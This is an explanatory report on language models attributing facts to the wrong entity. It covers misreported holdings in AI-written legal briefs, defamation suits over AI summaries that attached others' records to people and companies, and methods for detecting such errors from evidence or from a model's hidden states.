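"Content misrepresentation" can cover three different errors. In *Ohio Valley*, which concerned environmental permits, the Fourth Circuit said that courts reviewing an agency's assessment of environmental effects are generally willing to consider evidence outside the agency's own record. A brief could misreport the decision in any of these ways:

| What the brief says *Ohio Valley* decided | Error |
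|---|---|
| Courts may consider outside evidence in every lawsuit against a federal agency. | Distortion: the court said this about environmental cases |
| Whether a district court can review an opinion by the National Marine Fisheries Service. | Misattribution: a different case, *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, dealt with this question |
| An agency must read its entire record aloud in court. | Fabrication: presumably no court has ever held this |

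As with wrong birth years, a match is weak evidence when the holding is common. For example, many courts have said that an appeals court should accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. If a brief credits this rule to a case that never mentions it, many other cases would match.

These categories can be hard to separate in practice. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found that a lawyer in a federal prosecutor's office had used AI to write a brief that misreported three real Fourth Circuit decisions, including *Ohio Valley* and *Dow AgroSciences*. According to the brief, *Ohio Valley* held that a party can't add documents to an agency's record by speculating that more "may exist", but neither the words nor the idea appears in the decision.

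The quotations are fabrications, but the holdings may be misattributions. The court noted that the brief's legal arguments were valid, so another court may well have reached the conclusions that the brief credited to *Ohio Valley*. The court didn't look for such a case and didn't need to, since reading *Ohio Valley* was enough to show that the citation was wrong.

Liu and colleagues don't record whether a false holding belongs to another real case. They created some examples by having a language model alter the holdings in real briefs, which tends to produce distortions. In one example, the model changed the basis of a decision from a statute about the District of Columbia to the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The benchmark can therefore show that a checker detects an altered holding, but it doesn't separately test for holdings borrowed from other cases.

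### Earlier studies and misgrounded answers

The remaining false holdings in the benchmark come from *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues. They gave four language models the reporter citation and year of a case, asked twice for its main holding, and treated inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination. This method doesn't require anyone to read the case, but it misses errors that a model repeats.

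Liu and colleagues chose one answer for each of 300 cases, favoring answers that had passed the consistency test, and 115 of the chosen answers had passed it. When they checked all 300 in Westlaw, only 42 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 answers that passed the test were wrong. The 258 false answers would be a good sample for studying misattribution, because models wrote them without anyone planting an error, and a legal expert could search for real cases with the same holdings.

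By 2025, attention had moved to research tools that retrieve legal documents before they answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools of this kind and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They call an answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source that doesn't support it, and they count it as a hallucination even if it gets the law right.

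A misgrounded answer is a misattribution error only if it credits the cited case with something a court decided in a different case. This distinction is hard to make in a brief, because lawyers read a citation after a sentence as a claim that the court supports that sentence.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) studies agents that search Chinese law over several steps, and sorts their errors into 27 types. One type, "citation–content misapplication", covers citing real sources that don't apply or don't say what the agent claims. The paper's example is the claim that Article 1062 of China's Civil Code governs a married couple's joint debts. Article 1062 governs their joint property and Article 1064 governs the debts, so this is a misattribution error. But the same type would include an article that the agent described correctly and applied to the wrong situation. Another type, "party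 confusion", covers reversing the roles of two parties, which is also a common form of misattribution.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and agent designs on 3,414 problems. The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the ReAct design, made at least one error in 89% of its attempts. This rate is much higher than one would expect for everyday legal questions, because the researchers kept only those fixed-answer questions that six other models had failed on every attempt. Checking the final answer isn't enough, because on questions the agents answered correctly, an average of 68% of attempts still contained a legal error in the reasoning. The researchers give no overall rate for misapplied citations or party confusion, so it isn't clear how many of these errors involved a real source described incorrectly.

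### How judges treat real cases cited for the wrong point

Judges disagree about whether misreporting a real case counts as fabrication. In *Fivehouse*, all three decisions at issue exist, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina described the brief as containing "fictitious authority". It compared the lawyer's conduct with that of lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. The court relied on its general power to punish abuse of the judicial process, rather than the usual rule against baseless arguments, because the legal arguments were valid.

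The court wrote that serious sanctions would ordinarily be justified, but it issued only a public reprimand because the lawyer had already suffered professionally. It also held his lack of candor against him. He had first blamed a clerical error and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him about each false passage. The outcome therefore can't show how the court would punish misreported cases alone.

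Judge Gabriel Gorenstein, a federal magistrate judge in New York, took a narrower view in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*. In the passages reproduced in *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (Volokh, 2026), he did not count otherwise correct citations with the wrong case name as fabricated. Nor did he count cases on the right topic whose holding the lawyer had completely mischaracterized, though he called these errors "grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions". The $2,500 penalty was for citations to cases that no one could find by name, or that were not where the lawyer said they were and had nothing to do with the point. The Tinch citation would probably count as fabricated on this test, even though each of its parts is real.

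One practical reason to treat the errors differently is that a nonexistent case is strong evidence that a lawyer used AI without checking, while a wrong number or an overstated holding may be a human mistake. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten errors in the briefs from before ChatGPT, including a reference to volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of volume 567. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* also notes that lawyers distorted the meaning of cases long before they had AI.

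In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers over nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations, and set a standard that covers both kinds of error. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the judges wrote that it isn't enough to check that the AI's citations are real and roughly on topic, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason". Every citation in *Fivehouse* would pass a search for the case name, but a lawyer who read the decisions would find that at least some were wrong.

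This difference in effort also makes court records a poor guide to how common each error is. Anyone who searches for a nonexistent case soon suspects a problem, but someone has to read the decision to notice a misreported holding. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations that labels each error as fabricated or misrepresented. Its entry for *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, lists four fabricated authorities and one misrepresented one. Some judges don't separate the two categories. Cronkite News (2025) reports that an Arizona judge described 12 of the 19 cases in one brief as "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", a single count that could include all three errors about holdings.

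Both kinds of error have also appeared in judges' orders. Folsom's *Bogus AI-Generated Case Citations* reports that in *State v. Payne*, a Georgia murder case, the state's chief justice said a trial court's order cited at least five nonexistent cases and at least five more that did not support the point. In *Torres v. Munoz*, a California dispute over a dog, one lawyer's filing cited an invented case, along with a real one under the wrong number and for the wrong proposition. The other side's lawyer repeated both citations in a draft order, which the trial court adopted, according to AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*. In these disputes, the people who sign the documents are blamed, whereas people who sue for defamation over AI output usually sue the company behind the model.

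Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked false citations quoted in judges' opinions to the real cases with the same numbers, according to the UNC Law Library. Lexis now plans to warn readers and to label each suspected error as one of four types: a fictional citation, a fictional name on a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation or a fictional holding. There is no separate label for a real holding attributed to the wrong case.

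## People and companies given someone else's record

When a language model attributes someone else's criminal record to a person, that person has no part in writing the text and may never see it. Some people and companies in this position have sued for defamation, which broadly means a false statement that damages a reputation. The court papers often show whose record it really was.

### Battle v. Microsoft

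In 2023, an AI-written summary on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, presented two men with similar names as one person. Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who runs a business called The Aerospace Professor. Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently, is a convicted terrorist. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the summary introduced "Jeffrey Battle, also known as The Aerospace Professor", and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States.

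As in the Dick Hanley biography, each fact is true of a real man and only the combination is false. The nickname identifies the educator, and few readers would notice that Bing used the convicted man's spelling, though one could argue that this spelling makes the sentence about prison true of the man it names. The law firm BCLP, in *AI and Your Business Libel Risks*, calls this kind of combination "libel-by-juxtaposition".

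Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023, without a lawyer, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024) explains that Battle had held a Microsoft account since 2003, and that its terms require almost any dispute about Bing to go to a private arbitrator. Account holders must click "Next" to accept each update to the terms, and Microsoft stated that Battle last did so in October 2023, three months after suing. In October 2024, the court ordered arbitration and put the case on hold without deciding whether the summary was defamatory.

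Battle's case, the clearest example of the error, has therefore produced no public ruling on whether merging two people is defamation. The outcome depended on Battle's Microsoft account, not on what Bing wrote, so a person without one would not have faced the same obstacle.

### Invented, merged and exaggerated accusations

Eugene Volokh, a US law professor who specializes in free speech, separates cases like Battle's from cases where the model makes up the accusation. Columbia Journalism Review describes an example of the second kind from March 2023, when ChatGPT generated a response to Volokh claiming that a public figure had pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The response included an invented Reuters quotation as support.

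In Battle's case, Bing's AI summary merged accurate information about Jeffery and Jeffrey, removing a clue that they were two people. Volokh points out in the Technology Policy Institute interview *Large Libel Models* that an ordinary search might have shown separate stories about them, which might have alerted the user.

By June 2026, Volokh had a third group of cases, in which AI summaries allegedly overstate the contents of published documents about the right person. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two such suits, which Volokh counted as the eighth and ninth libel suits over AI output in US courts. The three groups match the three kinds of false holding in legal briefs: fabrication, misattribution and distortion. Nine cases are far too few to show how common each error is, especially as people can sue only if they find out what a model has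 written about them.

*Walters v. OpenAI* involves an invented accusation rather than a true one attached to the wrong person. In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. *First (?) Libel-by-AI (ChatGPT) Lawsuit Filed* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2023) quotes Walters's complaint, which alleges that every statement about him was false. The real suit wasn't about embezzlement, so the accusation didn't belong to another defendant.

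The Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025, deciding the case without a trial. It found that Riehl had seen warnings about errors and hadn't believed the answer, that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault, and that there was no evidence of harm. None of these reasons depends on the accusation being invented, but the one about Riehl's disbelief would be harder to apply if a user had found a real record that seemed to confirm the accusation.

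The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google also concerns claims that a model allegedly made up. According to Adams (2026), the complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including accusations by an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Several outputs placed Starbuck at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Many other people did take part, but that isn't enough to make the claim a misattribution error, because the complaint doesn't link Starbuck to a particular rioter whose record the model might have used.

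Three other people received records that do seem to have belonged to someone else.

- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped expose bribery at a company owned by Australia's central bank. In 2023, ChatGPT described Hood as one of the offenders and as having gone to prison. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but later dropped the matter. Putting the whistleblower among the offenders reverses the roles in one event, though the prison term may have been a separate invention.
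- Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on criminal trials for many years. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes from those reports. The true subjects were the defendants.
- Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, lost a concert booking in December 2025 after a Google summary falsely described MacIsaac as a sex offender. The record apparently belonged to another man with the same surname.

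Ambiguous names are a good explanation for the Battle and MacIsaac cases, but not for Hood's or Bernklau's. The articles named the right Martin Bernklau, but the model confused the reporter with the people he wrote about. Both cases look more like failures of binding, although news accounts of a wrong answer can't show what happened inside the model.

### Wolf River Electric and the Minnesota lawsuit

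Language models can also attribute one company's record to another with a different name. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over several AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above search results. One said that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices.

Wolf River Electric's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), shows that Minnesota sued solar companies in April 2022. It quotes a local news report that names four sales companies and several lenders, and states that the attorney general's announcement lists ten parties, none of them Wolf River. Google had cited both pages as sources. The company nevertheless accuses Google of fabricating the lawsuit, and PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) calls it nonexistent.

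That makes the claim a misattribution error rather than a fabrication. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) also describes the dispute as one about a company wrongly named as a defendant in a state action against others. The state did sue the other firms, but that doesn't prove they did what it alleged.

The error also varied between overviews. Some dated the lawsuit to 2022. Another dated it to March 2024 and listed Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although the company doesn't lend money. Another mentioned settlements that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. Correcting the sentence about 2022 would have left the other errors in place.

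The complaint contains a clue to how the company's name got mixed up with the lawsuit. It states that the attorney general's announcement and the local news report never mention Wolf River. It states only that a third source, a *Star Tribune* article on hidden fees in solar sales, doesn't report such a lawsuit or the misconduct that Google described, which leaves open whether the article mentions Wolf River. If it does, the model may have combined it with the other two pages because all three concerned solar sales in Minnesota.

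The courts have not yet decided whether Google is liable. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state court where it began, because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reproduces the ruling. Google had 30 days to act after receiving a letter in which Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, but it took 87. Wolf River later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Its most concrete evidence is of much smaller losses. For example, it alleges that one customer canceled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had written, even after the chief executive explained that it was false.

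### The Munich publishers

A German case from 2026 did lead to a ruling on the content. The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing company, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary GeraMond. In January 2026, a Google search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" returned an overview stating that yes, the shop was known for dubious business practices. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business.

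A regional court in Munich examined the accusations one by one (LG München I, 2026), so its findings can be used to separate the misattributions from other errors.

| Claim about one or both publishers | What the court found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Billed customers for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place | The claim came from the law firm's article, which concerns another business | Misattribution |
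| Had links to certain other companies | No cited page makes the connection, and a sworn statement denies it | Fabrication |
| Lured customers into unwanted subscriptions | The customer reviews that Google submitted don't support this | Possibly misattribution |
| Ignored letters and failed to unlock paid content | The claims may come from reviews of the publishers, but Google didn't show that they were true | Unproven |
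| Worked with a debt collector | The claim isn't damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers didn't disprove it | Unclear |

*Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* says the AI overview confused the publishers with other companies. That is right for the claim about phone calls, but Google argued that several other claims came from complaints about the publishers themselves. The overview seems to have mixed other companies' conduct with complaints about the publishers, and an invented business link made the mixture look coherent.

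The Munich and Minnesota cases also both began with a damaging search suggested by Google's autocomplete, "scam" in one and "lawsuit" in the other. A search for a company's name and "lawsuit" tends to bring up pages about lawsuits in the same industry, whether or not the company is involved. If it isn't, the model has to distinguish it from the firms on those pages to answer correctly. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of court papers, which don't describe how Google's system works internally.

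By the time of the hearing, a newer version of the overview warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, so the system could distinguish the two at least some of the time. The court still issued an injunction, because nothing guaranteed that the old text wouldn't return. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Richard Connor of the German broadcaster DW reported that Google planned to appeal.

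### What a claimant must prove

The rules vary by country and by US state. As Adams sets out, a claimant in Delaware has to show five things:

1. The statement is of a kind that damages a reputation.
2. Someone other than the claimant received it.
3. It refers to the claimant.
4. The recipient understood its damaging meaning.
5. It caused harm, though for some especially serious accusations the claimant doesn't have to prove a specific loss.

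The claimant must also show the defendant was at fault. A private person can often win by proving negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

#### A fact that is true of someone else

Showing that an accusation is true of another person is no defense, because it must be true of the person readers will take it to describe. The Munich court applied this reasoning to the claim about phone calls, which it treated as untrue partly because the source article was about somebody else.

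The same reasoning limited Google's freedom to express an opinion. The court classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects even if it is harsh or unfair. But the opinion rested mainly on the supposed link to other companies, and without that link, the publishers' interest in their reputation outweighed Google's interest in expressing it.

The third requirement, that the statement refers to the claimant, can be harder to meet when the fact is true of someone with a similar name. If Bing had written only that "Jeffrey Battle" went to prison, the sentence would have been true of the man who spells his name that way. The educator could complain because the summary also used his nickname. Wolf River doesn't have this difficulty because the overviews gave its full name.

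#### Whether the company should have caught the error

A real source can help a claimant prove negligence, because the output can be checked against it. According to the Munich court, Google could have compared the overview with the pages it cited, and failed to do so even after the publishers complained. In their case and Wolf River's, searching the cited pages for the company's name might have exposed the error, because some of those pages never mention the company. That check would work less well for Battle, since a search for "Jeffrey Battle" would find another man's conviction.

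An AI company could reply that it can't easily check every answer to every user, even if a single comparison is easy. In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh (2023) acknowledges a related drawback of holding these companies liable, which is that judges and juries without technical training may have to decide which safer designs were feasible. The Munich court avoided much of this question because a claimant in Germany can get an injunction without proving fault. The publishers hadn't asked for damages in that proceeding.

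Actual malice is harder to prove against a company whose software wrote the text. Complaints to the company are the most obvious evidence, because they at least give it notice that something is wrong. Starbuck alleges that he first alerted Google in December 2023 and that false statements continued for almost two years. Google argued that his legal complaint didn't show actual malice, but in July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At that stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the allegations are true and considers only whether the claimant could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google acted with actual malice.

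#### Whether readers would believe it

A misattributed record may be more convincing than an invented one, because anyone who looks up the terrorism conviction will find a real case against a man named Jeffrey Battle. The canceled contract in Wolf River's complaint suggests that a company's denial may not be enough. But nobody in these cases measured how often readers believe each kind of error, and an invented accusation can also do harm if nobody checks it.

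Courts have disagreed about how much warnings help the AI company. In *Walters*, the warnings counted in OpenAI's favor. The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know they should check the links. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes a complete statement on its own, and noted that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every source. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* argues that disclaimers can't protect a company from libel claims in general, because a user who accepts the risk of errors can't give up the rights of the person the errors describe.

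#### Whom to sue

Misattribution leaves the victim with few people to blame. In the Munich case, the law firm that warned about another business had published nothing about the publishers, and none of the other pages Google cited contained the disputed connection. The court gave this as a reason for treating the overview as Google's own statement. Otherwise, the victim of a false claim that wasn't obviously unlawful could have no one to sue.

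Other German courts have been more cautious. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a Berlin court decided a few days later that users understand such summaries as information from third-party websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial communication. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich ruling on reputation. PPC Land reports that in 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but found that the disputed one wasn't false when read in full.

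People in the European Union have another option, because the General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to keep the personal data they process accurate. An error can breach that rule without damaging anyone's reputation, so the rule could cover harmless mix-ups, such as giving someone a namesake's birth year. The regulation doesn't help companies. The Munich court held that it protects only natural persons, so the publishers had to rely on German law.

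## Detecting misattribution from evidence and from the model's internal state

One way to detect a misattribution error is to compare the text with outside evidence, as the Munich court said Google could have done. A developer with access to the model can also look for signs of error in its computations as it generates the text. The two methods need different things to catch the error in "metoprolol is excreted unchanged in the urine", and they fail for different reasons.

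### Checking the named subject's record

The simplest way to check a sentence that attributes a fact about metformin to metoprolol is to look up only metoprolol, the named subject. The checker rejects the sentence because the label for Toprol-XL, a brand of metoprolol, contradicts it. The checker never sees metformin's label, so it can't mistake that label for support. D-FActScore applies the same principle to people who share a name.

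This check works only if the subject is clear and the record covers the property in question. If the label didn't mention elimination, a strict checker would flag the sentence but would also flag every true statement the label omits, while a lenient one would accept the error.

A checker may also have trouble locating the error, because most of the metoprolol sentence is right. The kidneys do excrete the products of the drug's breakdown, and only the word "unchanged" is wrong. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov et al., 2026) splits a sentence into a series of facts, each adding one detail to the last. "Metoprolol is excreted in the urine" would come before "metoprolol is excreted unchanged in the urine". If the evidence supports the shorter fact but not the longer one, the program marks the added word.

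Rykov and colleagues tested the program on HalluEntity, Yeh and colleagues' set of labeled ChatGPT biographies. It beat the strongest earlier detector by 15.3 points of average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks false units above true ones when false units are rare. The program compares each fact with every part of the reference text and keeps the best score. This is safe when the text is about one person. If the text also included metformin's label, a program that compared facts without checking their subject could take its best score from the label.

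### Searching for the true subject

Metoprolol's label shows that the sentence is false, but not whether it is a misattribution error or a fabrication. To find out, a checker has to list the entities the property is likely to be true of and look for it in each one's record. For a claim about a drug, the list could include drugs with similar names and drugs in the same class. For a claim made by an agent, it would include the subject of every record the agent opened.

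| Metoprolol's label | Another candidate's label | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the claim | Supports it for that drug | Misattribution error |
| Contradicts the claim | No candidate's label supports it | False, but either a fabrication or true of a drug missing from the list |
| Doesn't mention the property | Supports it for that drug | Possible misattribution error |
| Supports the claim | Supports it for that drug | True of both drugs |

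The last row shows why this search can't replace the check on metoprolol. Atenolol's label would support "treats high blood pressure", but the statement is also true of metoprolol, so a match for another drug doesn't by itself indicate an error. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that a detector should trace each entity in an answer to its evidence to tell real support from accidental matches.

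The search fails if the true subject isn't on the list. A longer list reduces that risk but produces more chance matches and takes more work, since checking 20 claims against ten candidates each requires 200 extra comparisons.

A pharmacist correcting the sentence doesn't need to know where the error came from, but a developer might, because the source can suggest a remedy. If an agent keeps taking values from the record next to the right one, having it process the records separately may help.

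### Comparing repeated answers

A checker without any reference source can ask the model the same question several times. Suppose it asks ten times how metoprolol leaves the body. The model answers "unchanged in the urine" six times and "mostly broken down by the liver" four times, so at least four of the answers must be wrong. A measure called semantic entropy turns this disagreement into a number. It groups answers that have the same meaning and, if $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, calculates

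$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

The result is 0.67 in this example, and it would be 0 if all ten answers agreed.

Disagreement among a model's answers doesn't show which one is right, and the majority may be wrong. But it can expose some of the errors that *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls semantic illusions, because in those cases the model can also give the right answer.

Semantic entropy fails when the model repeats the same error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 15 extra answers per question for a set of trivia and science questions. For errors where the answers varied, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82% to 92%, depending on the model and the questions. For errors that the model repeated every time, the AUROC was 36% to 54%, about the same as guessing or worse.

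That failure follows almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for being consistent. Two other results are more informative. Classifiers that read the models' hidden states also did worse on the consistent errors in every comparison. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many consistent ones.

A second model can help detect a model's consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer. Having a second model read the answer, and adding its hidden states to the classifier, raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's consistent errors on science questions from 79% to 87%. But two models that rely on the ending "-olol" could still give the same wrong answer about metoprolol.

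### Uncertainty about single words and names

Semantic entropy applies to a whole answer, so it can't locate one error in a long biography. A detector can instead use the probability that a model assigns to each word. Yeh and colleagues tested five probability-based scores on HalluEntity with 17 open models.

With Llama 3 8B, the three scores that rely mainly on the probabilities of individual words reached an AUROC of only 57%. A fourth score, which gives more weight to words that affect the sentence's meaning, reached 67%. The best score, Focus, reached 78%. It scores only names and other keywords, and raises a word's score if the model was uncertain about earlier words it attends to. Even at its best threshold, Focus found 66% of the false units, and only 38% of the units it flagged were false. Larger models rarely helped.

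Many of the false alarms were correct names. A name can have a low probability because many other names would fit the sentence, even if the model has learned the right one. The models also tended to become more confident toward the end of a sentence, even though errors made up 36% of the last six words and only 9% of the first six. In the metoprolol sentence, the error is in the second half.

ChatGPT wrote the biographies but 17 other models scored them, so the scores measure how improbable the text was under those models, rather than how uncertain ChatGPT was when writing it. The labels also don't separate misattributed facts from invented ones, so the study can't show which kind is easier to detect.

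### Whether misattributed facts look more certain than invented ones

There is good reason to expect that they do, because a model's training text may contain "excreted unchanged" many times near the names of other drugs, but it would not contain an invented acid. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of error directly, but two studies have tested the idea that strong associations make errors look like knowledge.

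In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two small open models for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They measured how much each wrong answer depended on the person's name by stopping the model from passing information from the name to later words and recording how much its answer probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" if it wasn't.

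Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | AUROC for associated errors | AUROC for unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 49% | 86% |
| Agreement among five answers | 62% | 84% |
| Classifier reading the last hidden state | 69% | 93% |

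The associated errors looked much like correct answers, both in the model's confidence and in its hidden states. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. These errors were also more common for famous people, making up 14% of answers about the most popular third of subjects but only 1% for the least popular.

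Associated errors differ from misattribution errors. In the paper's example, a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. Chicago is connected with Obama, so the model has the right person but the wrong relation. An unassociated error could be a guessed birth date or a fact about a namesake.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied something closer to assigning an entity a property common in its class. They trained small models on profiles of invented people. Each person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. Similarly, the ending of a drug's name can suggest a route of elimination that most but not all drugs in its class share. As $\rho$ rose, detectors based on confidence and on hidden states both got worse, and most performed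 poorly at $\rho = 0.9$.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. When the entities in a question and in the model's answer often appeared together in Wikipedia articles, the models reported more confidence and gave the same answer more consistently. The added confidence and consistency could be reasonable on their own, since a strong association often leads to the right answer. But in tests on two open models, detectors also got worse at finding errors as the association grew stronger, and most did barely better than guessing when it was strongest.

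When a strong association produces a misattributed fact, the model probably appears more certain of it than of an invented one. If the model instead doesn't clearly favor one of two subjects, its output probabilities may show the uncertainty. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models with vectors too short to store every fact, and these models split the probability between the right value and wrong ones.

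### Reading the hidden state

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, can use more information than confidence scores, which compress the model's computation into a few numbers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates and citations in models' answers as supported or not. They trained probes to predict these labels as a model writes.

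On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 87%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. A version that also made small changes to the model reached 90%. It caught 72% of unsupported entities while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones.

These probes may be worse at catching misattribution errors. As Obeso and colleagues point out, many factual errors state a false relationship between real entities, so there is no single invented entity to flag. For example, metoprolol and urine are both real, and only their connection through "unchanged" is wrong. The labeling program sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes could have learned to detect some of these errors, but the researchers don't report a separate score for them.

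Zhu and colleagues designed a detector specifically for claims that attach a fact to the wrong entity. Suppose an agent has read the labels for metoprolol and metformin and is about to write that metoprolol is excreted unchanged in the urine. Their detector would handle the claim as follows.

1. It takes the model's hidden state just before the model writes the value, "unchanged in the urine". The researchers choose which layer to read in advance.
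2. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives $p$, the estimated probability that the claim is an error.
3. A second calculation estimates which words the rest of the model would favor, given this hidden state. It adds up the probabilities of words linked to the attribute, which here might include "urine", "kidney" and "liver". The total is $\pi$.
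4. The detector adds the two scores on a logarithmic scale and flags the claim if the sum is above a threshold:

$$B = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log \pi.$$

The third step uses the "Jacobian lens" from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many texts and uses the average in place of the model's remaining layers. If $h$ is the hidden state, $\bar h$ a reference state, $F$ the calculation in the remaining layers and $J$ the average Jacobian, the estimated final state is

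$$\hat h = F(\bar h) + J(h - \bar h).$$

The model's usual output step then turns $\hat h$ into word probabilities. Because of the averaging, the result shows what the hidden state tends to make the model say in general, not just in this sentence.

Suppose the probe gives the metoprolol claim an error probability of 0.8, and the attribute words have a total probability of 0.01. Then $B = \log 4 + \log 0.01 \approx -3.2$. A claim with an error probability of 0.05 and a total attribute-word probability of 0.0001 would score about −12.2. With a threshold of −8.8, one of those the researchers used, the detector would flag only the metoprolol claim.

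Neither score compares "unchanged in the urine" with a drug label. The detector has learned to recognize hidden states that tend to come before errors, so it can flag a claim but can't give the right value.

### How the detectors compare

The test set contained 274 claims from shopping answers by Qwen3-32B, of which 156 were errors and 118 were correct. The table shows each method's AUROC and how many errors and correct claims it flagged at one threshold.

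| Method | AUROC | Errors caught | Correct claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 58.2% | 63% | 57% |
| Language-model checker, right entity's evidence only | 71.9% | 59% | 15% |
| Language-model checker, no such limit | 75.9% | 63% | 11% |
| Language-model checker that must cite evidence | 78.8% | 79% | 21% |
| SelfCheckGPT, one extra answer | 81.5% | 88% | 49% |
| Entailment model | 82.9% | 84% | 40% |
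| Linear probe alone | 88.8% | 92% | 37% |
| New detector | 96.2% | 87% | 10% |

An entailment model is a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers to the same request. When it used five extra answers instead of one, its AUROC fell to 69.3% and it flagged 254 of the 274 claims. The AUROC column gives the fairest comparison, because the researchers tuned the new detector's threshold on separate development data but used one fixed threshold for the other methods.

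Part of the new detector's success may come from patterns peculiar to this data. A simple classifier using only word frequencies reached 77.9%, so wrong claims can often be identified from their wording alone. About two thirds of the test claims also followed a sentence pattern from the training data. On the 93 claims that didn't, the detector still reached 95.0%, which suggests that it hadn't just memorized sentence patterns.

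Without the probe, the attribute score reached an AUROC of 89.4%, and at one threshold it flagged 120 of the 156 errors and no correct claims. This result is harder to explain, because it isn't obvious why a model that is ready to talk about an attribute should be more likely to get it wrong. Errors and correct claims may have tended to concern different attributes, such as features that the shopper had requested versus prices. The score could then be detecting the topic of a claim as much as a failure of binding. Zhu and colleagues say that their scores predict errors but don't establish what causes them.

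### Why limiting the evidence did not help

In this test, a checker given only the chosen product's page caught 92 misattribution errors and wrongly flagged 18 correct claims, while a checker without that restriction caught 98 and wrongly flagged 13. The restricted checker should have caught more errors, since it can't use another product's page as support for a claim.

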